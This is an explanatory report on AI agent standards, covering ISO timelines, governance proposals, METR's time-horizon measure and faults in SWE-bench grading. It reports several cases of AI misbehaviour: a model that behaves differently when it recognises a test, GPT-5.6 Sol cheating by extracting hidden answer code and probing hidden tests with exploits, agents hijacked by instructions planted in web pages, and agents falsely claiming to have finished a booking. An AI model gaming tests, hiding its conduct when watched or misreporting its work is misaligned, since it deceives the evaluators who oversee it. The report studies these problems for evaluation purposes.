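# Safety and Evaluation Standards for AI Agents: Can They Keep Pace with Capabilities?

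## What it means for standards to keep pace with AI agents

An AI agent is one or more AI models plus software that lets them use tools and take actions towards a goal. Agents write and run code, browse the web, send email and spend money, often for hours and with little supervision. A technical standard is an agreed document that sets requirements, test methods or terms for repeated use, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Many governments, researchers and companies believe that standards for testing agents and making them safe must advance as fast as the agents' capabilities. They mean different things by this, and some of these goals are far harder to meet than others.

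### Why actions are harder to judge than answers

There is no agreed threshold at which an AI system counts as an agent. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, declines to set one and instead describes four properties that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree: complex goals, a complex environment, independent planning, and direct action. A chatbot that advises a hacker takes little direct action, while a system that carries out the whole intrusion by itself has all four properties to a high degree. The second *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as an AI that plans, works through many steps with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its environment with little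 or no human oversight. The lack of a clear threshold makes standards harder to write, because a requirement must either apply to a product or not.

The harness, which many researchers call scaffolding, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions. A typical harness sends the model a prompt, turns the reply into a command, such as opening a page or running code, and includes the result in the next prompt. This loop repeats until the agent reaches its goal or gets stuck. The trajectory is the full record of these steps, as opposed to the final result.

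Booking a flight, a common example of an agent's work, shows how testing an agent differs from testing a chatbot. A chatbot asked for the best Friday flight to Lisbon replies with a sentence. A grader can check whether the flight exists and the price is right, and if the answer is wrong, the traveller loses only a few minutes. An agent given the same request picks a fare, enters a passport number and pays.

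An agent's mistake may already have cost money by the time anyone checks. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI paper on the subject by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

An agent can also book the right flight by a bad trajectory. It might have tried the wrong credit card first, or sent the passport number to a site that didn't need it. It might have obeyed instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, which security researchers call agent hijacking. A test that checks only for a valid booking would pass the agent in all of these cases. So an evaluation (a structured test of what an agent can do, how reliably it does it, or how safely it behaves) needs to examine the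 trajectory as well as the outcome.

An agent's risks depend on its harness as well as its model. A model in a harness with a spending limit and a confirmation step carries very different risks from the same model in a harness with a saved payment card and neither safeguard. Bengio and colleagues warn that results may depend substantially on the system's configuration and the test set-up. They want evaluation reports to state the system version, the environment, the task, the success criteria, what the testers did to draw out the system's abilities, and the assumptions linking the observed behaviour to a risk.

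Errors also add up over steps. If a booking takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time but can't recover from mistakes, it completes about two bookings in three. In a crude example from 2024, Toner and colleagues asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Agents have improved enormously since then, but people now give them much longer tasks, and Bengio and colleagues still find consistent gaps between agents' results on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and what they do reliably in practice.

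A newer difficulty is that some models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Bengio and colleagues cite Apollo Research, a testing organisation that evaluated Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and concluded that its results could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. An agent that books flights without error in a test may therefore behave less well in real use.

### Four kinds of standard

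Standards do several different jobs, and the flight-booking agent has a use for each.

Some standards define terms. Without a shared definition, one company can claim "human oversight" because a person approves an agent's payments, and another can claim it only because a person could have cancelled them.

Other standards define a test method. A standard for testing resistance to hijacking might specify which hidden instructions to plant in which web pages, how many attempts to run and what counts as a successful attack. A buyer could use the results to compare two booking agents, but the standard would not set a limit on how many successful attacks are acceptable.

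That number belongs in a performance requirement. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper about large networks of interacting agents, proposes such requirements, with minimum standards for how well each agent resists hostile inputs and certificates for the agents that meet them.

Management-process standards apply to the organisation that runs the agent. They cover who may give it a new tool, who hears about a wrong booking, and who may switch it off. A company could fully comply with such a standard even if its agent were bad at booking flights.

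A performance requirement can't be checked without a test method, and the test method is ambiguous unless its terms are defined. A committee can write a management standard without agreeing on how to measure anything, so management standards are probably the easiest kind to produce early.

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product or an organisation meets a standard. The company can do it itself or bring in an outside party. Agents make this harder because a model update or one extra permission changes what the assessor examined. Tomašev and colleagues propose re-certifying agents periodically as benchmarks improve. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, whose work features in Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, argues that a risk rating should cover the model as its operator will deploy it and be revisited after updates or safeguard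 failures.

### How a formal standard gets written

The best-known route to a standard is through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards bodies, and committees of those bodies develop the standards. The ISO/IEC Directives (2026) set out the stages. In an optional preliminary stage of up to 24 months, a committee can study technology that is not yet mature enough for a standard. The main stages are then as follows:

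| Stage | What happens | Time under the Directives |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must commit experts | 12-week vote, or 8 if shortened |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | No fixed length |
| Committee | National bodies comment on successive drafts until the chair finds consensus | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
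| Enquiry | All national bodies vote. Two-thirds of participating members' votes must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12-week vote |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final draft under the same thresholds | 6-week vote |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Within 6 weeks |

Consensus here means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity, so an opponent has a right to be heard but no veto.

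The default voting and comment periods total 38 weeks. A committee can cut this to 20 weeks by shortening the proposal vote, skipping the committee stage and, if the enquiry draft passes without technical changes, skipping the approval vote. When a standard takes years, most of that time goes into drafting and getting people to agree rather than into the ballots.

According to ISO's *Update project timeframe*, a help page for committee managers, every project now gets a standard 36 months, and a project for a full International Standard can have one extra year. ISO has removed its 18- and 24-month tracks. Many projects may finish sooner, but the full process can also take longer than 36 months, because the clock starts only after the proposal vote, stops while laboratories run comparison tests, and ends at the approval stage, with a vote and publication still to come. A standard proposed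 at the end of 2026 could appear in 2030 without missing a deadline or using the extension. Meanwhile, agent capability doubles every few months, as measured by the research organisation METR.

Under the Directives, a committee is supposed to cancel a project or turn it into another kind of document if it will probably finish so late that the market adopts some other solution. The usual alternatives are a Technical Specification and a Publicly Available Specification, and a committee can publish its working draft as either one when the market needs something quickly. Published standards also need to be reviewed, generally at least once every five years, according to the AI Standards Hub, a British information service.

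Formal standards bodies have noticed agents. A study group on security standards at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, increased its work items on agents from eight to 25 in a year, Biometric Update reports. A work item is a project that someone has opened, so the increase shows demand for standards but very little about how many are being completed.

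### Faster documents

Other kinds of document don't need an international ballot. A government agency, for example, can publish guidance after its own consultation. In the United States, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has asked industry how to apply existing identity and authorisation standards to agents, because adapting those standards is quicker than writing new ones. Guidance has the agency's reputation behind it but usually isn't legally binding.

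Industry specifications can move faster still. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI systems to data and tools, in November 2024, and Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents. No national bodies voted on either release. Companies have a commercial reason to adopt them, because a product is worth more when it connects to more systems.

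That commercial pull does not necessarily favour safety. Tomašev and colleagues worry that if standard protocols make it very easy to connect agents, the network of agents could grow faster than its safety infrastructure. Standards as a whole therefore cannot be treated as separate from capabilities and compared with them. Connection standards add to capability, so an industry that was very good at writing them would widen the safety gap.

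A code of practice is a list of conduct that companies undertake to follow, or that a regulator endorses. It can tell a company to monitor its agents without specifying a test for whether the monitoring works. The 2023 paper by Shavit and colleagues was an early attempt at the raw material for one. They divided responsibility among the model developer, the deployer who builds and runs the system, and the user, and offered seven practices:

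- check that the agent suits the task;
- limit its possible actions and require approval for some of them;
- set sensible default behaviour;
- keep its activity legible to people;
- monitor it automatically;
- make its actions attributable to someone;
- keep the ability to interrupt it.

They argue for agreeing on a baseline with the earlier example of the ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld their credit card, and even the airline could have insisted on human consent, so each can blame the others. With an agreed baseline, a court or an insurer could ask who had departed from it. The OpenAI group did not claim to have written that baseline. They attached open questions to every practice, which they said someone would have to answer before codifying anything.

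Three years later, Bengio and colleagues published a companion report on managing the risks of agents, with ten principles. An agent should hold only the permissions its task needs, carry a traceable identity, leave records that an auditor can use, and pass validation before deployment. It should withstand attacks, stay stable when it works among other agents, and remain under checks while it runs. People should be able to interrupt it, follow what it is doing and oversee it. Much of the 2023 list reappears, sometimes under the same names. Interoperable tools exist for carrying out some of the principles, but the methods for others, especially those that concern many agents acting together, are still research problems. People seem to have known roughly what to require of agents for a while, but have been slow to turn those requirements into something a tester can check.

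### Three versions of the claim

The mildest version of "standards must keep pace" is that work on safety and evaluation should get resources comparable to work on capability. Biometric Update quotes a statement of this sort from Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information: "As AI capabilities advance, AI safety capabilities must advance alongside them." Her statement sets no deadline and no consequence for falling behind. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which drew on more than 100 contributors and a meeting in May 2026, has the same aim for research. Bengio and colleagues find that investment in capabilities still outpaces safety efforts, and they call for faster public and private investment so that safety research can keep up.

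They also say that robust standards and policy frameworks must match the scientific progress. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which complicates the case for more research. If they are right, a bigger research budget would not have helped with those incidents, because somebody still had to make companies use the existing methods.

A stricter claim about timing is that a standard should exist before anyone deploys the capability it covers. Tomašev and colleagues come close to saying this. They see a "pressing requirement" for standards on agent safety, interoperability and reporting, and they want those standards written with enough foresight to cover abilities that are only now emerging. They would also make baseline safety requirements a condition of entry, so that an agent that didn't meet them could not join the market. This is a research proposal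 for a future economy of agents, and they acknowledge that many of its measures are not yet fully developed.

Politicians have asked for something similar. On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which 22 leaders signed. It calls for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluators with sufficient access, and common standards coordinated among governments. Testing can be mandatory only if a usable test exists, so the demand relies on the timing claim without stating it. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, did not sign.

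The waiting claim is that capability should wait until the standards exist. It goes further than the timing claim, which requires the writers of standards to hurry but does not require developers to stop if the standards are late. Neither Teo's sentence nor the Singapore Consensus includes that requirement. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar mechanism, in which restrictions apply automatically when monitoring detects that agents have crossed a capability threshold, for example through a sudden jump in benchmark scores or in the rate at which an agent creates new agents. The restrictions would quarantine the agents and ration their computing resources. But they would be triggered by the agents' behaviour, not by a missing standard. OpenAI's later proposal to limit capability until monitoring improves is closer to the waiting claim.

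The three claims also need different evidence. Budgets and staffing bear on the effort claim. Dates settle the timing claim, and with a 36-month allotment for formal standards those dates are unforgiving: a committee that relied on the ISO route alone would have to guess, about three years ahead, what agents will be able to do. The waiting claim is in force only if some developer has actually held something back. (Whether early standards are a good idea in the first place is a further argument.)

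### Five questions for any case

Announcements about agent standards tend to blur these distinctions, and a new "framework" can be anything from a glossary to a legal duty. Readers can tell which it is by asking five questions.

- What did they set? A vocabulary, a test, a pass mark and a management process are all "standards", and only some of them say anything about whether an agent is safe.
- Who set it? A developer that writes its own test knows the system best and has the most to gain from an easy one. An international committee has wider legitimacy and more people to satisfy.
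- How fast did they do it? The useful measure runs from the event or request that started the work to a document that someone can apply, set against what agents learned to do in the same months.
- How binding is it? A standard can define how an agent proves its identity and what records it must leave, but as Biometric Update points out, it cannot decide who has to comply, who inspects, or what the penalty is. Governments decide that, and the World Bank has advised them not to wait for standards to mature. Contracts and insurance can also give a voluntary document some force.
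- What evidence is there that it works? A prompt publication date is no help to a traveller whose agent has bought the wrong ticket. Better evidence would be fewer successful hijackings after companies adopt the standard, or test scores that predict how agents behave in real use. Such evidence will often be thin, since Bengio and colleagues describe AI auditing as still immature, and developers keep gaming and saturating the benchmarks that auditors might otherwise rely on.

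## METR's time horizon: a measure of agents that ran out of tasks

The best-known measure of how fast AI agents are improving is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Unlike a standards body, METR can change its test without a ballot, but by the spring of 2026 it had run out of tasks hard enough for the best agents.

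### How the measurement works

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a goal that a program can check. The set that METR used for most of 2026, called Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks that range in length from about a second to more than 20 hours.

METR then times people doing the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are professionals with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. If METR has no successful time for a task, a researcher usually estimates one.

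Next, an agent attempts every task, typically six or eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR screens the attempts for cheating, with software and by hand. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, p, from the task's length, t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The fit has two unknowns for each agent, h and β. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, because the bracket is zero when t equals h, and σ(0) is one half. The other unknown, β, sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones.

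For example, a METR post of March 2026 on modelling assumptions gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an h of about 12 hours, and a β of about 0.6 roughly reproduces its other results. For a one-hour task, log 12 − log 1 is about 2.5 (using natural logarithms). Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the agent should pass about 82% of the time. Rearranging the formula gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is 12 hours × 0.1, or about 70 minutes.

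So the same agent has a horizon of 12 hours at a 50% success rate and 70 minutes at 80%. The gap is this wide because the curve is shallow. With a steeper curve (β = 1), the 80% horizon would be three hours.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though many readers take it to be the time an agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks as long as its horizon, rather than being 50% on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

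### From minutes to most of a day

METR (2026) released the 228-task suite on 29 January and re-estimated 14 models with it. Some of the results are as follows:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
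| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

The time horizon grew about 90-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, far too much to be explained by the error bars. The order of neighbouring models is much less certain because their error bars overlap heavily.

The new suite also changed METR's estimates for models it had already measured. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It also moved its tests to different software for running agents, and two of the five models it compared closely did significantly worse on the same tasks after the move.

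METR then corrected a statistical mistake on 3 March 2026. Its fitting procedure had penalized large values of β, which made every curve a little too shallow and inflated the 50% horizons of strong models. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's figure of 12 hours includes the correction, but the figures in the table do not.

On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. METR put the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

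### Growth over a three-year standards cycle

METR has published several doubling times, which cover different tasks and years. ISO's standard allotment for a project is 36 months, so the table shows how much the horizon would grow in that time at each rate.

| Basis | Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 5.6 | about 50-fold |
| Since 2023, original suite | 165 days | 6.6 | about 100-fold |
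| Since 2023, January 2026 suite | 131 days | 8.4 | about 330-fold |
| METR's rough estimate for 2024 | 4 months | 9 | about 500-fold |
| Since 2024, January 2026 suite | 89 days | 12.3 | about 5,000-fold |

Suppose that agents can do one-hour tasks when a committee begins its work. At the slowest rate, they can do tasks of a little over a working week when it finishes. At four months per doubling they can do three months of full-time work, and at the fastest rate about two and a half years of it. (The January figures predate METR's correction, which probably makes the recent rates slightly slower.)

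The doubling time is METR's most robust result, but compounding makes even small errors in it matter. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, reworked the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. Yet if the doubling time is within 10% of four months, the time horizon could grow anywhere from about 290-fold to 1,000-fold over three years. A committee could reasonably conclude that agents will be able to do far longer tasks by the time it publishes, but it couldn't use these numbers to decide which tasks to write requirements for.

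### How the test ran out

The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had successfully timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. METR's February 2026 progress report already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all the tasks in it.

At that point, small choices in the analysis start to have large effects. When METR altered Opus 4.6's data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. In the real data, the model occasionally fails very easy tasks. A steep curve would give those failures almost no probability, so the fitting procedure flattens the curve to allow for them. The flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length, and the suite has no tasks over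 30 hours that could pull it back down.

A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. About 15% of the suite is public, and removing those tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to seven. Nearly all of the difference comes from the model's high scores on a few machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

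The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain too. METR found that 80% of its researchers' estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length. With errors this large, the tasks listed as longest tend to be ones whose length researchers overestimated. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

A different problem arose in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in its standard harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR's June 2026 report on the model gives three results from the same set of runs:

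| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Discard those attempts | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count it as success | over 270 h | far beyond the reliable range |

Each of these rules can distort the estimate. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the agent's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the usual rule puts the model roughly level with Opus 4.6, while the most generous one gives it a time horizon of nearly seven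 working weeks.

METR said it did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. That was probably sensible, but it meant using the trend to interpret a measure that is supposed to show when a model departs from the trend.

By September 2026 METR was using other tests alongside its old suite or in place of it. That month it evaluated whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. It had ten business days of access and used five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of conceptual argument. In November it published an 11-week study inside the company, which concluded that the pace of AI development there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests,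 had very roughly doubled, mostly with the help of AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders can't check the conclusion as they can check the time-horizon data.

METR published results on longer tasks on 20 November, more than six months after the warning about the 16-hour limit. The results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks far longer than those in the original suite and some that depend on judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities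 were still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What the critics say, and METR's replies

The most common complaint is that nearly all the tasks involve software. METR agrees that a horizon in one field is a poor guide to the level in another. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and computer use, often with less robust data. It found similar exponential trends but very different levels. The horizon for visual computer use, which an agent needs to book flights through a web browser, was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If that ratio still held, a model with a 12-hour software horizon would manage only 7 to 18 minutes of human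 work when operating a computer by sight.

Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than real ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares projections from METR's chart with data on real research work inside AI companies. He finds that agents with an 80% success rate handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. The projections are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

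The comparison isn't exact. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled newcomer, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. That difference alone could reduce the gap to a factor of three or four. He also based his projections on a general index of AI ability, because METR had no reliable horizons for the newest models. Still, METR concedes much of his underlying point. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

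Naam also argues that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than the projections. If he is right, the three-year figures above exaggerate the change a standards committee needs to worry about. Still, the growth is not slow. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026.

The 50% success threshold is another weakness, since few people would let an agent spend their money if it succeeded only half the time. A January 2026 METR note on the measure's limitations, by one of its main authors, says that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones. The fitted curve for Opus 4.6 would put its 99% horizon at about 20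 seconds, but the curve is too unreliable at that success rate for the estimate to be meaningful.

METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects the 99% horizon to do the same. Given METR's own description of its method, this reply is not very strong.

The January note says the 80% figure is not a fully independent estimate, because a two-parameter curve cannot fit the top and bottom of the data separately. Some of the agreement between the two trends may therefore come from the shape of the curve.

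METR and its critics disagree least about the objection to extrapolation. The same note calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". All of METR's tasks at that time were self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months involve other people. It is unclear whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works completely alone. The note defends the long-run slope and the claim that people can use it to infer the rate of improvement on software and research tasks. It does not claim that doubling the horizon doubles the amount of work people can hand over.

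### What a standard would need to specify

A standard or a law might use a time horizon as a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer must add stronger safeguards. A threshold such as "a 50% time horizon of four hours" would also need to specify the fields covered, the harness and the version of the task set, because GPT-5 scored 2 hours 18 minutes on METR's original suite and 3 hours 34 minutes on the next. The rule should also state the longest task for which testers have measured human times, and treat any result near or above that length as "too high to measure". For a safety rule, such a result should probably count as crossing the threshold.

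Testers need to set the rule for handling cheating before the test, because a developer that could choose the rule afterwards could have placed GPT-5.6 Sol above or below almost any threshold between 12 and 270 hours. They also need to set the prompts in advance, since METR believes that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat. Testers could report the horizon under all three treatments of cheating and give the rate of cheating separately.

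Uncertainty in the estimate matters even when the model doesn't cheat. GPT-5's central estimate on the January suite is below four hours, but its interval runs from about two hours to eight. A standard has to specify which end of the interval to compare with its threshold. A regulator most worried about missing a dangerous model would choose the upper end, and one most worried about burdening a harmless model would choose the lower end.

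A standard also needs a renewal date for its tasks. The usual five-year review would be far too slow, since METR's three task sets appeared about ten months apart and the second was nearly saturated within weeks. A committee could put the method in the standard and keep the tasks in a separate list. A testing body would replace that list every year, or sooner if the best agents start to pass most of the longest tasks.

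## SWE-bench: a coding test with faulty grading

METR's suite ran out of tasks that the best agents would fail. On SWE-bench, a coding benchmark whose scores AI companies routinely quoted when they released a model, the best agents still failed about a fifth of the tasks, but the grading for many of those tasks rejected correct answers.

### How a bug report becomes a test

SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on the website GitHub, where users report bugs or request features by opening an "issue". A programmer then proposes a code change that resolves the issue, usually with tests to show that it works. Each SWE-bench task is based on an issue that has already been resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

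SWE-bench then grades the result with two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the agent has fixed the bug. The second passes on the old code and is run again to check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent never sees the tests, and its code must pass all of them. This grading is inexpensive and needs no human judge, but it is reliable only if tests written for one programmer's fix also pass on other correct fixes.

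SWE-bench's tests were often faulty. Some required details that weren't in the issue, and others could fail because of the operating system or Python version. In 2024 OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks. Three engineers checked each task, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

The new version came out in August 2024 and soon became a standard metric in release announcements for leading models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Like the Model Context Protocol, it became a standard because companies used it. OpenAI also tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that guides its decisions about dangerous capabilities, so a faulty score could mislead its safety staff as well as its customers.

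### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the agents or the tests, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable model or person.

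The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix, which affected 35.5% of the audited tasks. One task asks for a change that lets a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The name doesn't appear in the issue, so if a correct solution calls the function something else, the tests crash before checking it.

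Another 18.8% had tests for features not mentioned in the task description. In one case, a programmer had fixed three bugs in a mathematics library at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose these tasks because a model kept failing them, and tasks that agents pass reliably are less likely to have tests that reject correct answers. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, which is 16% of the full 500. That is a minimum, because the audit did not examine the other 362. Some of those could have the opposite fault, with tests so lax that a wrong fix passes, and an audit of failures wouldn't find it.

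An agent that solved every task except the 82 would score about 84%, so at 80.9% there was very little left to measure. An agent could still exceed 84% if it remembered the original fixes, because it could then pass some of the unfair tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter was added to the software around version 4.1.

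OpenAI then checked for memorised answers more systematically. For every task, it had GPT-5 question three models from different companies over 15 turns to see how much of the task and its solution they could recall. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task's description and solution from little more than its ID number.

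The two faults made each other worse. When a test required something the description left out, a model that had seen the answer in training had an advantage over a model that was better at programming but hadn't seen it. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark and stopped reporting scores on it.

OpenAI didn't say how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorised, so nobody can correct the old scores by subtracting those tasks. It was also auditing a test on which it competes. But it published examples of the faulty tasks, which anyone can compare with the public code.

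### The replacement lasted about five months

In the same post, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, ran the benchmark itself for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* and reproduced the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. Reproducing a score confirms that the test was run as described, but a faulty task will give the same wrong result to everyone who runs it properly.

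The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, with a researcher making the final decision, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation.

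| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| How OpenAI chose tasks to audit | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that a filter flagged |
| Faulty tasks found | about 82 | 200 to 249 |
| Share of the benchmark | at least 16% | 27% to 34% |
| When OpenAI recommended it | August 2024 to February 2026 | February to July 2026 |

The table doesn't prove that Pro was the worse benchmark, because the second audit screened more widely and also looked for lax tests.

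The best agent passed 80.3% of Pro's tasks, although at most 73% are sound if 27% to 34% are broken. Lax tests explain some of the difference, but they were the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in only 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. An agent that passed all of those tasks and every sound one would still score no more than 77%. So the best agent must also have passed some tasks with unfair tests or misleading instructions. It might have guessed what the tests required, or it might have seen the answers, since OpenAI's February check found some memorisation of Pro, though much less than of Verified.

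If a committee had opened an ISO project around SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, it would have had until August 2027 to finish. OpenAI abandoned both that benchmark and its successor before then. But OpenAI says better models now make it practical to find faults that were previously too expensive to look for, so some of the progress that makes one benchmark obsolete also makes the next one easier to check.

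### What a correct result can hide

SWE-bench grades only the finished code, and even correct tests miss much of what a software team cares about. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that the projects' maintainers would not accept about half of the solutions that pass. For agents that spend money or handle personal data, it is a bigger problem that the grading ignores what the agent did to reach its result.

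Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote that paper, makes this point with the flight-booking example in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). He adds that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even in a case this simple.

An agent can say in its closing message that it made a booking when it didn't, so Anthropic defines the outcome as the final state of the environment, in this case whether the reservation exists in the database. Checking the database catches the false report, but not a mistake in how the agent made the booking, such as paying with the wrong person's card.

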